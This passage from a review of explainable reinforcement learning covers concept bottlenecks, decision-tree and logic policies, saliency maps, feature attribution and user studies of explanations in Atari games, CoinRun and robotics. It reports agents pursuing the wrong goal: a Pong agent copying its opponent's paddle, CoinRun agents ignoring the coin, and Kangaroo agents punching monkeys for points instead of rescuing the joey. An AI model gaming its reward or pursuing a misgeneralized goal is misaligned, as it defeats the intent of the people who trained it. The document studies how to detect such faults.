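| Vision-language model chooses directly | 43.1% | 68.0% | 19.6% | 5.5% |

The tree did better than the linear rule on the three harder tasks, perhaps because the right skill in those tasks depends on combinations of conditions. The trees had at most seven levels, and four levels were enough for good results on most tasks. The Coffee task remained difficult, and its results varied widely between runs.

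A person can use such a tree to find the cause of a mistake. In one case, the bread was already in the microwave, but the robot chose to open the door instead of closing it. The path through the tree showed that it did so because the value for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, just below the tree's threshold of 0.578. When Wen and colleagues set the value to 1, the tree chose to close the door, so they could tell that perception was at fault and the rule was sound. This would be hard to establish with a single large network.

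### Can a unit carry more than its name?

A common objection to concept bottlenecks is leakage, where a unit can pass on information beyond the concept it is named after. Suppose a Pong agent has a unit for "ball above paddle" with values between 0 and 1. The unit might output 0.95 when the ball is far above the paddle and 0.65 when it is only slightly above. Both values count as "yes", so the concept is correct in both cases, but a decision-maker that moves the paddle up only when the value exceeds 0.8 is responding to the distance. The explanation "the paddle moved up because the ball was above it" would then omit that the ball had to be far above it.

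The combined loss encourages concept values to carry extra information whenever that information increases the reward, particularly if $\lambda_C$ is small. ConceptTree's training can have a similar effect, because part of its objective is how well the concept values predict the expert's skill. Removing this part moderately reduced performance, perhaps because the concepts became less accurate or because they no longer carried extra information. The microwave example also shows that the tree uses whichever threshold best predicts the skill, rather than treating 0.5 as the border between "no" and "yes".

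LICORICE keeps the reward from influencing the concept predictor by training the predictor only on concept labels and freezing it while PPO trains the decision-maker. The reward then cannot cause the predictor to encode hidden information in its units. But the units' values may still happen to vary with the distance of the ball, and PPO can teach the decision-maker to use that variation.

Hard concepts close this gap by rounding each value to 0 or 1 before the decision. Raman and colleagues define all their concepts this way. Rounding also discards useful information, since $k$ hard concepts can distinguish at most $2^k$ situations, or eight for three concepts. Hard concepts can still be wrong if the reward trains the predictor, because it could learn to output "ball above paddle" falsely in a few states where moving up increases the reward.

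SCoBots have the strongest protection against concepts that don't match their names, at least when OCAtari supplies the objects, because no part of the concept layers is trained. For example, a concept named "distance" is calculated as a distance in pixels. If the object extractor is learned, however, the objects themselves may not match their labels.

Engineers can test for leakage by rounding a trained agent's concept values and running the agent again. If its actions change, the decision-maker was using more than the yes-or-no answers. The usual measures, reward and concept error, would not reveal this, as in the Pong example, where both would be excellent.

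### What if a concept is missing?

The opposite objection is that the concepts may leave out something the agent needs. If two states have the same concept values, the decision-maker has to treat them alike, however well it is trained. Delfosse and colleagues give the example of Ms. Pac-Man, where a list of objects and their distances doesn't describe the maze. A ghost ten pixels away is dangerous in the same corridor but harmless behind a wall. In Skiing, Grandien and colleagues' learned extractor did not output which way the skier was facing.

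A single image may not show which steps a robot has already carried out. In ConceptTree, a robot using concepts from the current image alone completed 35.7 per cent of the bread task. Adding the concepts from the previous step raised this to 84.6 per cent.

Raman and colleagues' abstraction error can measure how incomplete a set of concepts is, since it is large when the concepts merge states that differ in value. People can use it to detect that something is missing, but they still have to work out what it is and name it. Incompleteness also makes leakage more likely under the combined loss, because information with no unit of its own can increase the reward only by passing through the existing units.

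The most direct reply is to add the missing concept, as SCoBots allow people to do with a new relation. Another is a side channel that carries unnamed information past the bottleneck:

$$\pi(s) = f(g(s), r(s))$$

Here $r(s)$ is a list of unnamed learned numbers. Zabounidis and colleagues included an optional channel of this kind in their concept-based agents in 2023. The channel removes the limit on performance, but someone reading the concepts no longer sees everything that influences the decision, and correcting a concept may have no effect. Delfosse and colleagues left such a channel out of SCoBots for this reason.

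### Mixing rules with a network

Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, keep the unnamed information in a separate policy and make its influence visible. Their agent has a neural network that plays from pixels and a set of logic rules that use named objects. It mixes the two sets of action probabilities:

$$\pi(s) = \beta\,\pi^{\text{neural}}(x) + (1-\beta)\,\pi^{\text{logic}}(z)$$

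The network receives the image $x$, the rules receive the list of objects $z$, and the network's weight $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that can change at every step. If $\beta$ is 0.9, the network gives "punch" a probability of 0.7 and the rules give it 0.1, then the agent punches with a probability of 0.64, of which 0.63 comes from the network.

A language model, GPT-4o, writes the rules and the functions that check their conditions. In Seaquest, one rule is to go up if the oxygen is empty, and another is to go left if a diver is to the left of the submarine. Each rule has a weight, which PPO trains together with the network. In the version with the most readable mixture, $\beta$ also comes from rules. In Kangaroo, where the player climbs ladders while monkeys attack and throw coconuts, these rules favour the network if a monkey or a coconut is close, and the logic policy if nothing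 is nearby.

Shindo and colleagues tested BlendRL on three games. Scores in the table are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and a human player gets 100. NUDGE is an earlier method that uses only logic rules.

| Game | PPO from pixels | NUDGE | SCoBots | INTERPRETER | BlendRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 26.1 | 112.1 | 149.7 | 64.4 | 474.4 |
| Seaquest | 14.8 | −3.6 | 52.2 | 20.8 | 94.7 |
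| Donkey Kong | 28.4 | 1.7 | 5.8 | 25.1 | 48.4 |

The mixture clearly outperformed both PPO from pixels and the methods that rely on rules or trees. It also had an advantage over PPO unrelated to mixing, because the language model supplied knowledge about how to play. The comparison with NUDGE suggests that the network contributes a lot, especially in Seaquest, where logic rules alone did slightly worse than random play.

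In BlendRL, $\beta$ shows how much of an action's probability came from the network and how much from the rules. A side channel inside a single decision-maker gives no such measure. But the higher $\beta$ is, the less of the action the rules explain. When the kangaroo walks to a ladder with nothing around, a person can read the rule that sent it there. When a monkey attacks, a person can read that the network took over because the monkey was close, but not why the kangaroo then punched instead of dodging.

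## Do these explanations reveal an agent that acts for the wrong reasons?

A high score shows that an agent's actions work, but not why the agent chooses them. The agent may rely on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training but is incidental to the task. The shortcut does no visible harm until the cue changes or disappears, so an explanation is especially useful if it exposes the shortcut before then.

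### The Pong agent that followed its opponent

Delfosse and colleagues found a shortcut of this kind by reading the decision tree of an SCoBot, their agent that chooses actions from named objects and relations. They had trained it on Pong without human guidance. In the decision they examined, the tree compared the heights of the agent's and the opponent's paddles and largely ignored the ball.

This strategy works because the built-in opponent follows the ball with only a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues ran a random player for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames, and found a correlation of 99.6 per cent between them. An agent that keeps its paddle level with the opponent's is therefore nearly always level with the ball.

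They checked this reading of the tree in two altered versions of Pong. In NoEnemy, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. In LazyEnemy, the opponent stands still after returning the ball, so its height no longer shows where the ball is as the ball approaches the agent. In NoEnemy, both the SCoBots and agents that had learned to play from pixels with PPO did about as badly as random players.

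The pixel agents' failure was surprising because their saliency maps had looked reassuring. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, all of which a good player can use to reach the ball and aim it past the opponent.

Delfosse and colleagues repaired the SCoBot by removing the enemy from its list of objects, so the agent had to learn to use the ball. The guided agents, which also lacked some other unnecessary concepts, played normal Pong about as well as the unguided ones, and they could also play against an invisible enemy. They won without any information about the enemy by hitting steep shots that it struggled to catch.

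The evidence is conclusive for the SCoBot. The tree that chose its actions implied that it would fail without the enemy, and it did. The evidence is less clear for the pixel agents. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, state that such agents use the enemy's paddle to estimate the height of the ball. They probably do, but their drop in performance in NoEnemy shows only that their play depended on seeing the enemy in some way. They had never been trained on a screen with one paddle, and the missing paddle may have disrupted how the network processed the ball.

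LazyEnemy is a better test because every object stays visible, and Blüml and colleagues report that changing the enemy's behaviour also lowers performance. But an agent that combines information from the ball and the enemy might fail this test too. A more direct test would keep the ball's path the same, place the enemy's paddle at different heights, and check whether the agent's paddle moves to match.

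### How blurring produces a saliency map

According to Saulières, researchers calculate saliency maps in three ways: by altering parts of the image, from gradients, or from attention weights inside the network. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, altered the image by blurring a small area at a time. If the ball is in that area, the agent becomes less certain of where it is. The saliency of the area around pixel $(i,j)$ is

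$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I'_{i,j}) \rVert^2$$

Here $I$ is the original frame, $I'_{i,j}$ is the frame with the blur, and $\pi_u$ is the list of scores the network gives the actions before converting them into probabilities. Suppose blurring the ball lowers the score for "up" from 2 to 1, raises "down" from 0 to 1 and leaves "stay" unchanged. The saliency is then ½ × (1 + 1) = 1. It would also be 1 if the blur had raised the score for "up" by 1 instead. The map therefore shows where the agent's information comes from, but not how it uses that information.

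### Planting a cue that the agent should not need

Greydanus and colleagues tested their maps on a fault they had created. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. The hints showed which action a strong expert agent would most probably take. They trained one group of agents to imitate the expert with these hints and a control group with random hints.

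Both groups of agents reached at least human-level scores, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly in all three games, because only the agents with useful hints focused on the hint pixels. In a test with 31 students, each watched one agent of each kind play Breakout. The share who correctly judged the control agent to be more robust rose from 35.5 to 58.1 per cent when they saw the maps. However, they had already watched the same clips without maps, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing them twice.

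This is good evidence that a saliency map can expose a shortcut, but hint pixels are an easy case. They are separate from everything else on the screen, and an agent doesn't need them to play the game properly. The enemy's paddle in Pong is a harder case because an agent can have a legitimate reason to look at it. A map that highlights the paddle is consistent with both an agent that aims past the opponent and one that copies the opponent's movements.

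Greydanus and colleagues also studied an ordinary Pong agent trained with A3C, an algorithm closely related to A2C. The agent often won with a shot that its opponent could not return. Just before this shot, the map highlighted almost nothing except the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had memorised a precise series of actions and overfitted to its opponent. After the shot, the map centred on the ball. They considered this sensible because neither paddle could affect the outcome any more.

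Their suspicion about the opponent anticipated the later discovery, but they proposed a different mechanism. An agent that has memorised a series of actions should fail if the game sometimes repeats an action at random, while one that copies the opponent's height could adjust. A saliency map cannot replace such a test, particularly if an observer can explain the map whether or not it highlights the ball.

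### Moving the bricks and changing the score

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers had used saliency maps. They collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

They then tested three hypotheses of their own on agents trained with A2C, using a reimplementation of Atari games that let them change the game's state, such as an enemy's position. Changing the state still produces a normal image, whereas blurring or masking pixels can create images that the game would never produce.

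In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and strong agents often dig a tunnel through it so the ball can destroy bricks from behind. A saliency map highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlight should move with the tunnel. But when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks, the highlight became weaker on the left and stronger on the right. This heavy dependence on the tunnel's position is evidence against the agent having a general concept of a tunnel, although they measured the highlight and not where the agent sent the ball.

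The other two hypotheses concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The score display was often as salient as the player's character, so the agent might have been using the score to track its progress through a familiar game. The researchers fixed the displayed score, made it count down, reset it repeatedly or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward to varying degrees, typically because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency were 0.04 to 0.27. The saliency map correctly showed that an irrelevant display affected the agent, but it did not show how much a particular change would reduce the agent's reward.

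Finally, over 1,000 frames, Atrey and colleagues found no substantial relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency, although enemies had seemed more salient when they were close. When the researchers moved enemies closer or further away, the correlation was between −0.06 and 0.04 for each of the five enemies.

They recommended using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes the use of these maps in reinforcement learning as mainly exploratory. It also cites an experiment in which the attention of PPO agents became more similar to human gaze as the agents improved at Atari games. This is only mildly reassuring, because the Pong agents attended to the right objects and still failed.

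### Features inside a CoinRun agent

In the game CoinRun, the player runs and jumps through a randomly generated level, dodges enemies and buzzsaws, and collects a coin at the end. In 2020, researchers examined the inner workings of a PPO agent that had learned the game from 64 by 64 pixel images.

Instead of attributing the network's output to pixels, they attributed it to the activations of a hidden layer. If $a$ is the list of these activations and $F$ is the part of the network that computes the predicted return from them, the attribution is

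$$a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each activation is multiplied by its own entry in the integral. The method raises all the activations together from zero to their actual values and divides the resulting change in the prediction among them. The team then grouped activations with similar patterns of attribution into a few features. They could name several features, such as "coin", "buzzsaw" and "enemy moving left", by looking at the images that activated each one most.

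The agent failed about one level in 200, and the features helped the team work out why. In one case, an enemy blocked the view of a buzzsaw until it was too late to avoid it, and the network had no memory of having seen the buzzsaw earlier. The team also found errors that did not affect the agent's behaviour. In one, the predicted chance of success rose from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin.

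These accounts came after the failures, so the team also made a prediction. If the buzzsaw feature really is how the agent detects buzzsaws, removing it should make the agent run into them. For a feature that corresponds to the direction $v$, they changed the weights of the next layer so that it received

$$a' = a - \frac{v \cdot a}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

This removes only the part of the activations that lies along $v$. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each agent failed, by cause.

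| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

Each edit mainly increased the type of failure that the feature's name suggested. Failures due to enemies moving right also rose after the second edit, perhaps because enemies can change direction. But the explanation was incomplete, because the network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws. When the team made buzzsaws invisible, the original agent failed 32.2 per cent of levels because of them, far more than the edited agent did when buzzsaws were visible.

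The team suspected that the features were readable because the levels were varied. Their diversity hypothesis is that interpretable features tend to arise if and only if the training environment varies enough. An agent that sees few levels can memorise irrelevant details, such as background objects that show how far it is from the end. To test the hypothesis, the team trained agents on different numbers of levels, and two researchers judged what share of each agent's features made sense. On average, 20 per cent did in agents trained on 100 levels, and these agents completed about 63 per cent of new levels. With 100,000 training levels, the figures were 84 and 99 per cent.

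The ratings were very subjective. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher considered 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other 8.75 per cent. The researchers could also partly guess how many levels an agent had seen. They themselves called the hypothesis highly unproven.

### Running past the coin

In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. An agent can therefore earn the full reward by heading for the coin or by just running to the right. The 2020 team had noted that coins and long walls always appear together, so the network could divide the credit between them in different ways without much effect on its predictions.

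In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on a later version of the game, then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. An agent that simply gets stuck has instead lost its abilities.

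The score alone can make the failure look like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50 per cent because the coin often lies on the way to the end.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the value network. On 950 images from different parts of the levels, it predicted a much higher return near the end, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. Gradient-based attribution maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. Someone who saw these results might reasonably have predicted that the agent was heading for the wall.

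They tested that prediction by making the wall permeable. The agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases, although the value network's predicted return was highest just before the wall. The policy had learned to go right, while the value network had learned to associate the wall with reward. An accurate explanation of the value network would therefore have led to a wrong prediction about the agent's behaviour.

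Variety in training helps only if it separates the cue from the goal. Generating thousands of different levels did not separate them, because the coin was at the end of every one. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels, the agents pursued it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere. In a maze with cheese in the top right corner, however, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on its location.

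There is also no universal threshold for how reliable a cue must be before agents learn to rely on it. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studied agents that learn by reinforcement when to use a software tool. The agents picked up superficial cues in their instructions, but largely stopped doing so when a cue matched the task less than about 80 per cent of the time. In CoinRun, having the cue fail in only 2 per cent of levels already made a large difference.

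Some agents do the wrong thing because it earns more reward. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to rescue a young kangaroo at the top of the screen, but punching monkeys earns more points. Delfosse and colleagues found that unguided agents stayed at the bottom and punched monkeys. Anyone watching the agent play can see this problem, but watching the agent in training can't show whether it is pursuing the coin or the end of the level.

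### Making the games easier

Blüml and colleagues looked for shortcuts on a much larger scale. Their HackAtari collection contains more than 224 variations of 33 Atari games, most of them simplifications. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, one variation stops all the cars. In Kangaroo, another removes the monkeys and coconuts.

About 130 people each practised one of 15 games and then played the original and a variation. They did better on the variation in 13 games, slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man. The pixel agents did much worse on the variation in most games. Even IMPALA, the most robust of them, lost more than half its performance in ten of the 15.

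SCoBots had the smallest overall drop of any agent type, about 20 per cent. Their decision trees lost less than 30 per cent in nine of the 15 games. As expected, colour changes did not affect agents that used objects, but most changes to the rules still caused large drops. Named inputs evidently remove some shortcuts but not others.

Blüml and colleagues regard the drops as evidence of shortcuts because people found the variations easier. This is only partly convincing. People know from everyday life that a parked car is safer to walk past than a moving one, while an agent trained only on moving cars may not have learned how to act around a parked one. Its failure would then show that it can't handle the new situation, not that it had acted for the wrong reasons before. Telling the two apart requires looking at what the agent does in the altered game, as Langosco and colleagues did, and not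 only at its score.

### A test for explanation methods

Altered games can reveal faults without any explanation, but someone has to think of the right alteration. An explanation proves its worth if it points to one. This suggests a test for any method:

1. Take an agent with a known fault, planted or discovered earlier, and a similar agent without it.
2. Give the explanations to people who do not know which agent has the fault.
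3. Ask them to predict, from the explanations alone, how each agent will behave in several changed environments, including some where the change should not matter.
4. Run the agents and compare.

The harmless changes and the agent without the fault are there to catch false alarms. Without them, a person who always predicted failure would appear to find every fault. None of the experiments so far meets all these conditions, but several meet some.

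| Explanation | What it led people to expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps, hint pixels | Only some agents use the hints | Correct, by design of the experiment |
| Saliency maps, Pong | The agent uses all three objects sensibly | Random-level play with a hidden enemy |
| Saliency map, Breakout | The highlight will follow the tunnel | It did not |
| Attribution to hidden features, CoinRun | Removing a feature causes a specific kind of failure | Mostly correct |
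| Attribution on the value network, CoinRun | The agent heads for the wall | It ran through the wall |
| Decision tree, Pong | The agent needs the enemy's paddle | Random-level play with a hidden enemy |
| Concept bottleneck, DoorKey | Correcting a concept corrects the action | Correct in the examples shown |

Attributions have a mixed record. They worked best when researchers used them to find a part of the network and then changed that part. Researchers have hardly tested SHAP values for named inputs in this way, although Remman and Lekkas's suspicion that their wheeled robot had memorised a map would have suited such a test. In Pong, SHAP might have identified the enemy's paddle, but only if it handled correlated inputs without splitting the credit between the paddle and the ball.

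The Pong tree is the best single result, because it revealed a previously unknown fault and suggested how to test for it and repair it. But this is one success in one game, and the people who read the tree had built the agent. Nobody knows how often readers overlook a fault in a tree. A tree that only describes a network would need a separate test, since even a perfect match, like the fertiliser program's, can suggest the wrong reason.

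Most of the evidence for concept bottlenecks is about corrections. The door example of Ye and colleagues does not show that someone could have predicted a failure in a new environment. The Pong agent also had a concept bottleneck, but people found the shortcut by reading the tree on top of it. If a neural network had replaced the tree, they would have seen that the enemy's position was available to the agent, but not that the agent relied on it.

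### Faults that named inputs can hide

A readable policy shows how an agent uses its inputs, but not which inputs it needs and lacks. The repaired Pong agent, for example, receives no information about the opponent, so its tree cannot contain a bad rule about the opponent. If a new opponent could return steep shots, the agent would keep playing them, and every path through its tree would still look reasonable. To notice the problem, a reader has to compare the list of inputs with what the game requires.

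The choice of inputs can also determine the agent's goal without anyone noticing. A CoinRun agent given a list of objects that included the end wall but not the coin would learn to run to the wall, and it would earn full reward in training. Its tree would be short, accurate and easy to follow, and a reader who thought of the wall as the finish line might see nothing wrong.

Named inputs are even riskier when used to explain a network that plays from pixels. If someone distilled one of the hint-pixel agents into a tree over the positions of the ball and paddle, the hints could not appear in the tree. The tree might still match the agent's actions closely, because the expert's choices depend on those same positions. Replacing the hints on the screen with random ones would expose the fault immediately.

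## Do people understand the agent better?

The people who found the Pong agent's shortcut in its decision tree had built the agent, so only experiments with other participants can show whether a readable policy, or an explanation added to a network, helps people in general. Researchers have given these participants different tasks, and an explanation that helps with one may not help with another.

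### What researchers ask participants to do

| What researchers measure | Example in Pong | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next action | Will the paddle move up, down or stay? | People can often guess the answer |
| Predicting a goal or a failure | Will the agent still win if the opponent is invisible? | Requires agents with known goals or faults |
| Correcting the agent | Which of its concept values is wrong? | Requires someone who knows the right value |
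| Working with the agent | How many points do a person and the agent win as a team? | A team can do well without any explanation |
| Rating one's own understanding | How well do you understand the agent? | The rating may be unrelated to the other results |

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) discuss most of these measures. They argue that researchers should judge an explanation mainly by its actionability, or whether it changes what people do, because ratings measure only what people think of it. They would still collect ratings to check whether the people who feel confident are also right.

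They also recommend including a group that gets no explanation. Suppose participants predict 80 per cent of a Pong agent's moves correctly after reading its tree. Anyone who knows the game might do just as well without it, by guessing "up" when the ball is above the paddle.

Testing whether people can predict the agent's next action can also miss the most important faults. Someone who wrongly believed that the Pong agent followed the ball instead of its opponent would have predicted most of its moves correctly, and would have been surprised only when the opponent disappeared.

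A feeling of understanding is weaker evidence still, because a false explanation can be just as satisfying as a true one.

### Confident and wrong about Ms. Pac-Man

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, measured both people's accuracy and their feelings. They trained four DQN agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. They asked 100 people recruited online to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of its behaviour in one situation. Each person answered four questions for each of four types of explanation. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

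| Explanation | Correct answers | Correct answers when "very confident" | Average rating of understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.01 |
| Next action described in words | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24.4% | 3.23 |

People rated the description of the next action almost as highly as the video, although it led them to the right goal only about half as often. The forecast of rewards had the lowest rating and the second-highest accuracy. A researcher who had collected only the ratings would have ranked the methods wrongly. Towers and colleagues point out that two earlier studies, by Septon and colleagues and by Huber and colleagues, also found participants who were confident but performed poorly.

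With the forecast, people did well mainly on one goal. The agent that tried to lose a life was the only one with negative rewards, so people could recognise it by the minus sign, and they identified it 50.5 per cent of the time. They identified the other three goals about 30 per cent of the time on average. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to saliency maps and descriptions of the next action, which are meant to explain single actions. Some participants also reported that the explanations or the task confused them. The study had no group without an explanation, so it doesn't show how much of the video's advantage came from watching the agent play. A video shows what an agent does in a situation, but viewers have to infer why.

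### Following a tree step by step

Most user studies of readable policies have tested whether people can work out the policy's output, which is close to Lipton's definition of simulatability. In 2020, Silva and colleagues gave participants CartPole policies as a decision tree, a list of rules or a small neural network, and asked which action each policy would choose. People found the tree and the rules significantly easier to use than the network.

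In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, Paleja and colleagues ran a similar study with policies for driving on a motorway. They presented a policy as a tree, a paragraph of text or a neural network. Participants worked out the output of each version three times, giving both the acceleration and the lane change. The tree and the paragraph were easier to simulate and quicker to check than the network, and participants rated them as more interpretable. Information about the driving situation helped people work through the network faster, but it didn't speed them up with the tree or the paragraph, perhaps because it gave them more to read.

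These results confirm the useful but unsurprising point that people can follow a small tree more easily than a network's arithmetic. To understand a network, most engineers would use saliency maps, SHAP values or recordings of its behaviour rather than multiply its weights by hand. A fairer test of readable policies would give one group the tree and another group a network that drives equally well, along with the best available explanations of it, and ask both groups to predict what their agent does in new traffic.

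People can also follow a tree without understanding anything about the agent. In their 2025 study of SILVER, the method that turns Shapley values into a readable policy, Qian and colleagues recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning. They showed them situations from Ms. Pac-Man and a decision tree distilled from a PPO agent, and asked which action the tree would choose. The tree's inputs were the unnamed outputs of an image encoder. One of the paper's worked examples runs as follows:

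1. Feature 12 is 8,493.874, which is below 14,173.283, so go left.
2. Feature 4 is 530.9578, which is below 2,304.729, so go left.
3. Feature 2 is 5,753.206, which is below 6,694.608, so go left.
4. The tree chooses action 7.

A participant could answer every question correctly by comparing two numbers, without knowing whether the agent was chasing a ghost or running away from one.

Each participant completed only four trials. Qian and colleagues recorded accuracy and response time, then asked participants to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. They conclude that their approach substantially improves human understanding, but the study cannot measure an improvement because everyone saw the same kind of policy, with no other policy or explanation for comparison. They acknowledge that testing one policy in one game limits their conclusions.

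Their method also includes a comparison of trust, which Qian and colleagues describe again in *ReShap*. Participants watch pairs of clips, one of the original network and one of the readable policy, and rate how much they trust each agent's decisions. But viewers see only how well each agent plays, so they can't judge how readable its policy is. The tree distilled from the PPO agent scored slightly higher than the agent, so viewers might trust it more for that reason alone. If the two played equally well, equal ratings would show only that the clips looked equally good.

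### Explaining an action by its resemblance to an example

A prototype is an example that stands for a class of situations. In 2023, Kenny and colleagues introduced an agent that chooses actions by comparing the current situation with prototypes, so it can explain a left turn by showing a typical situation in which it turns left.

Their method, the Prototype-Wrapper Network, starts with a trained agent. Instead of passing the encoder's output straight to the last linear layer, the new agent measures how similar it is to the output for each prototype, and these similarities determine the action. Kenny and colleagues had people choose the prototypes. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, choose them automatically:

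1. Run the trained agent and record the encoder's output and the action at each step.
2. Train a small network that places states with the same action close together and states with different actions far apart, while keeping the local structure of the data.
3. Learn one reference point for each action.
4. Use the recorded state closest to each reference point as the prototype for that action.

In preliminary experiments, their agents performed as well as agents with hand-chosen prototypes and stayed competitive with the original networks. This helps user studies, because researchers can compare the explained agent with an unexplained one that plays about equally well.

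Kenny and colleagues reported that people in a user study performed better with prototypes than with standard explanation methods or no explanation. Their trust was also better calibrated, meaning they could better tell when to rely on the agent. Calibration is more relevant to understanding than an average trust rating, because people who don't understand an agent may trust it even when it is about to crash.

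Even so, a prototype does not show which similarity mattered. Suppose a driving agent turns left and shows an earlier left turn as its reason. A viewer will probably notice that the road bends the same way in both pictures, but the explanation would look the same if the encoder had matched the colour of the grass instead. Prototypes can therefore help people predict an agent's behaviour on familiar roads without revealing that it relies on a shortcut such as grass colour.

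### Reward bars and saliency maps

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports the most informative experiment on explanations added to a network. The researchers recruited 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken an AI course and assigned them to four groups. One group saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both and one saw neither. Everyone watched the same agent, so differences between the groups could not come from how well the agent played.

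The agent played a simple strategy game in which it had to attack an object in one of four areas of a map at each decision. Reward bars split its predicted return for each attack into types of reward:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Here $Q_c(s,a)$ is the return that the agent expects from reward type $c$, such as damaging an enemy fort or losing points for damage to a friendly one. By comparing the bars for two attacks, a viewer can see what the agent expects to gain or lose by choosing one over the other. Reward bars for a PPO agent would require additional networks, because PPO agents do not learn action values as this agent did.

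At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's choice, then saw what it did and received their group's explanation. At the end, they described in their own words how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. The table shows how much the explanations improved the scores. The last column is calculated from the test statistics that Anderson and colleagues report.

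| Comparison | p-value | Share of the variation in scores explained |
|---|---|---|
| Both explanations against neither | 0.005 | 12% |
| Reward bars against no reward bars | 0.012 | 5% |
| Saliency maps against no saliency maps | 0.086 | 2% |

Together, the explanations clearly helped people understand the agent, although most of the variation between people had other causes. The evidence that saliency maps help on their own is weak.

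Reward bars also helped a few people find a hidden fault. The agent predicted large penalties for attacking its own side, even when it was evaluating an attack on an enemy. It had learned these predictions during training, when it sometimes attacked friendly units at random, and they remained after the random attacks stopped. Only eight of the roughly 60 participants who saw reward bars noticed the problem, and nobody else did.

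Predictions did not improve in the same way. No group got better over the 14 decisions, and the best explanation varied from one decision to the next. For four decisions, at least 75 per cent of the people without an explanation predicted the attack correctly. For others, the agent did something people found counter-intuitive, and every group did worse than random guessing.

People who saw both explanations gave the best descriptions overall, but in three cases their predictions were the least accurate of any group. The group without explanations did best in those cases, often by using a simple rule such as "it attacks the weakest enemy". Participants with both explanations tried to take everything into account, and some complained that it was confusing. Seeing both explanations also added more time than the two added separately, and this group hit the time limit 17 times, compared with 10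 for the other three groups combined.

Most participants were experienced strategy-game players, and the game was far simpler than commercial ones. A real task with more objects and reward types would produce more bars and maps, so the overload could be worse.

*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested saliency maps that marked whole objects in Pac-Man instead of single pixels. Participants could match the maps with the right game situations, but overall the maps were no more helpful than ordinary screenshots for predicting what the agent would do.

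### Readable models and missed mistakes

The case for a small linear decision-maker depends on people noticing when a simple rule they can see goes wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in experiments with a total of 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of flats in New York with the help of a linear model, not an agent. The model used either two inputs or eight. Some participants saw its weights, and others saw only its predictions.

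People who saw a model with two inputs were best at working out what it would predict. But seeing the weights didn't make people more likely to follow the model when its advice was good, and it made them worse at noticing and correcting a large mistake. The researchers suspect the extra numbers distracted people from the flat's unusual features.

This is strong evidence that simulatability and fault-finding are different, but only indirect evidence about agents, because a price is a single prediction and the participants were new to the model. An engineer who studies a policy for a week may do better. But someone supervising a robot through a display of its decision rule would be in much the same position as the participants, with less time to think.

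Agents add a further difficulty because people have to work out what a rule leads to over many steps. In 2023, Siu, Leahy and Mann asked 62 people to decide whether formal specifications would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a grid-based game of capture the flag. A formal specification states exactly what an agent must do and when, such as always keeping a certain distance from an opponent.

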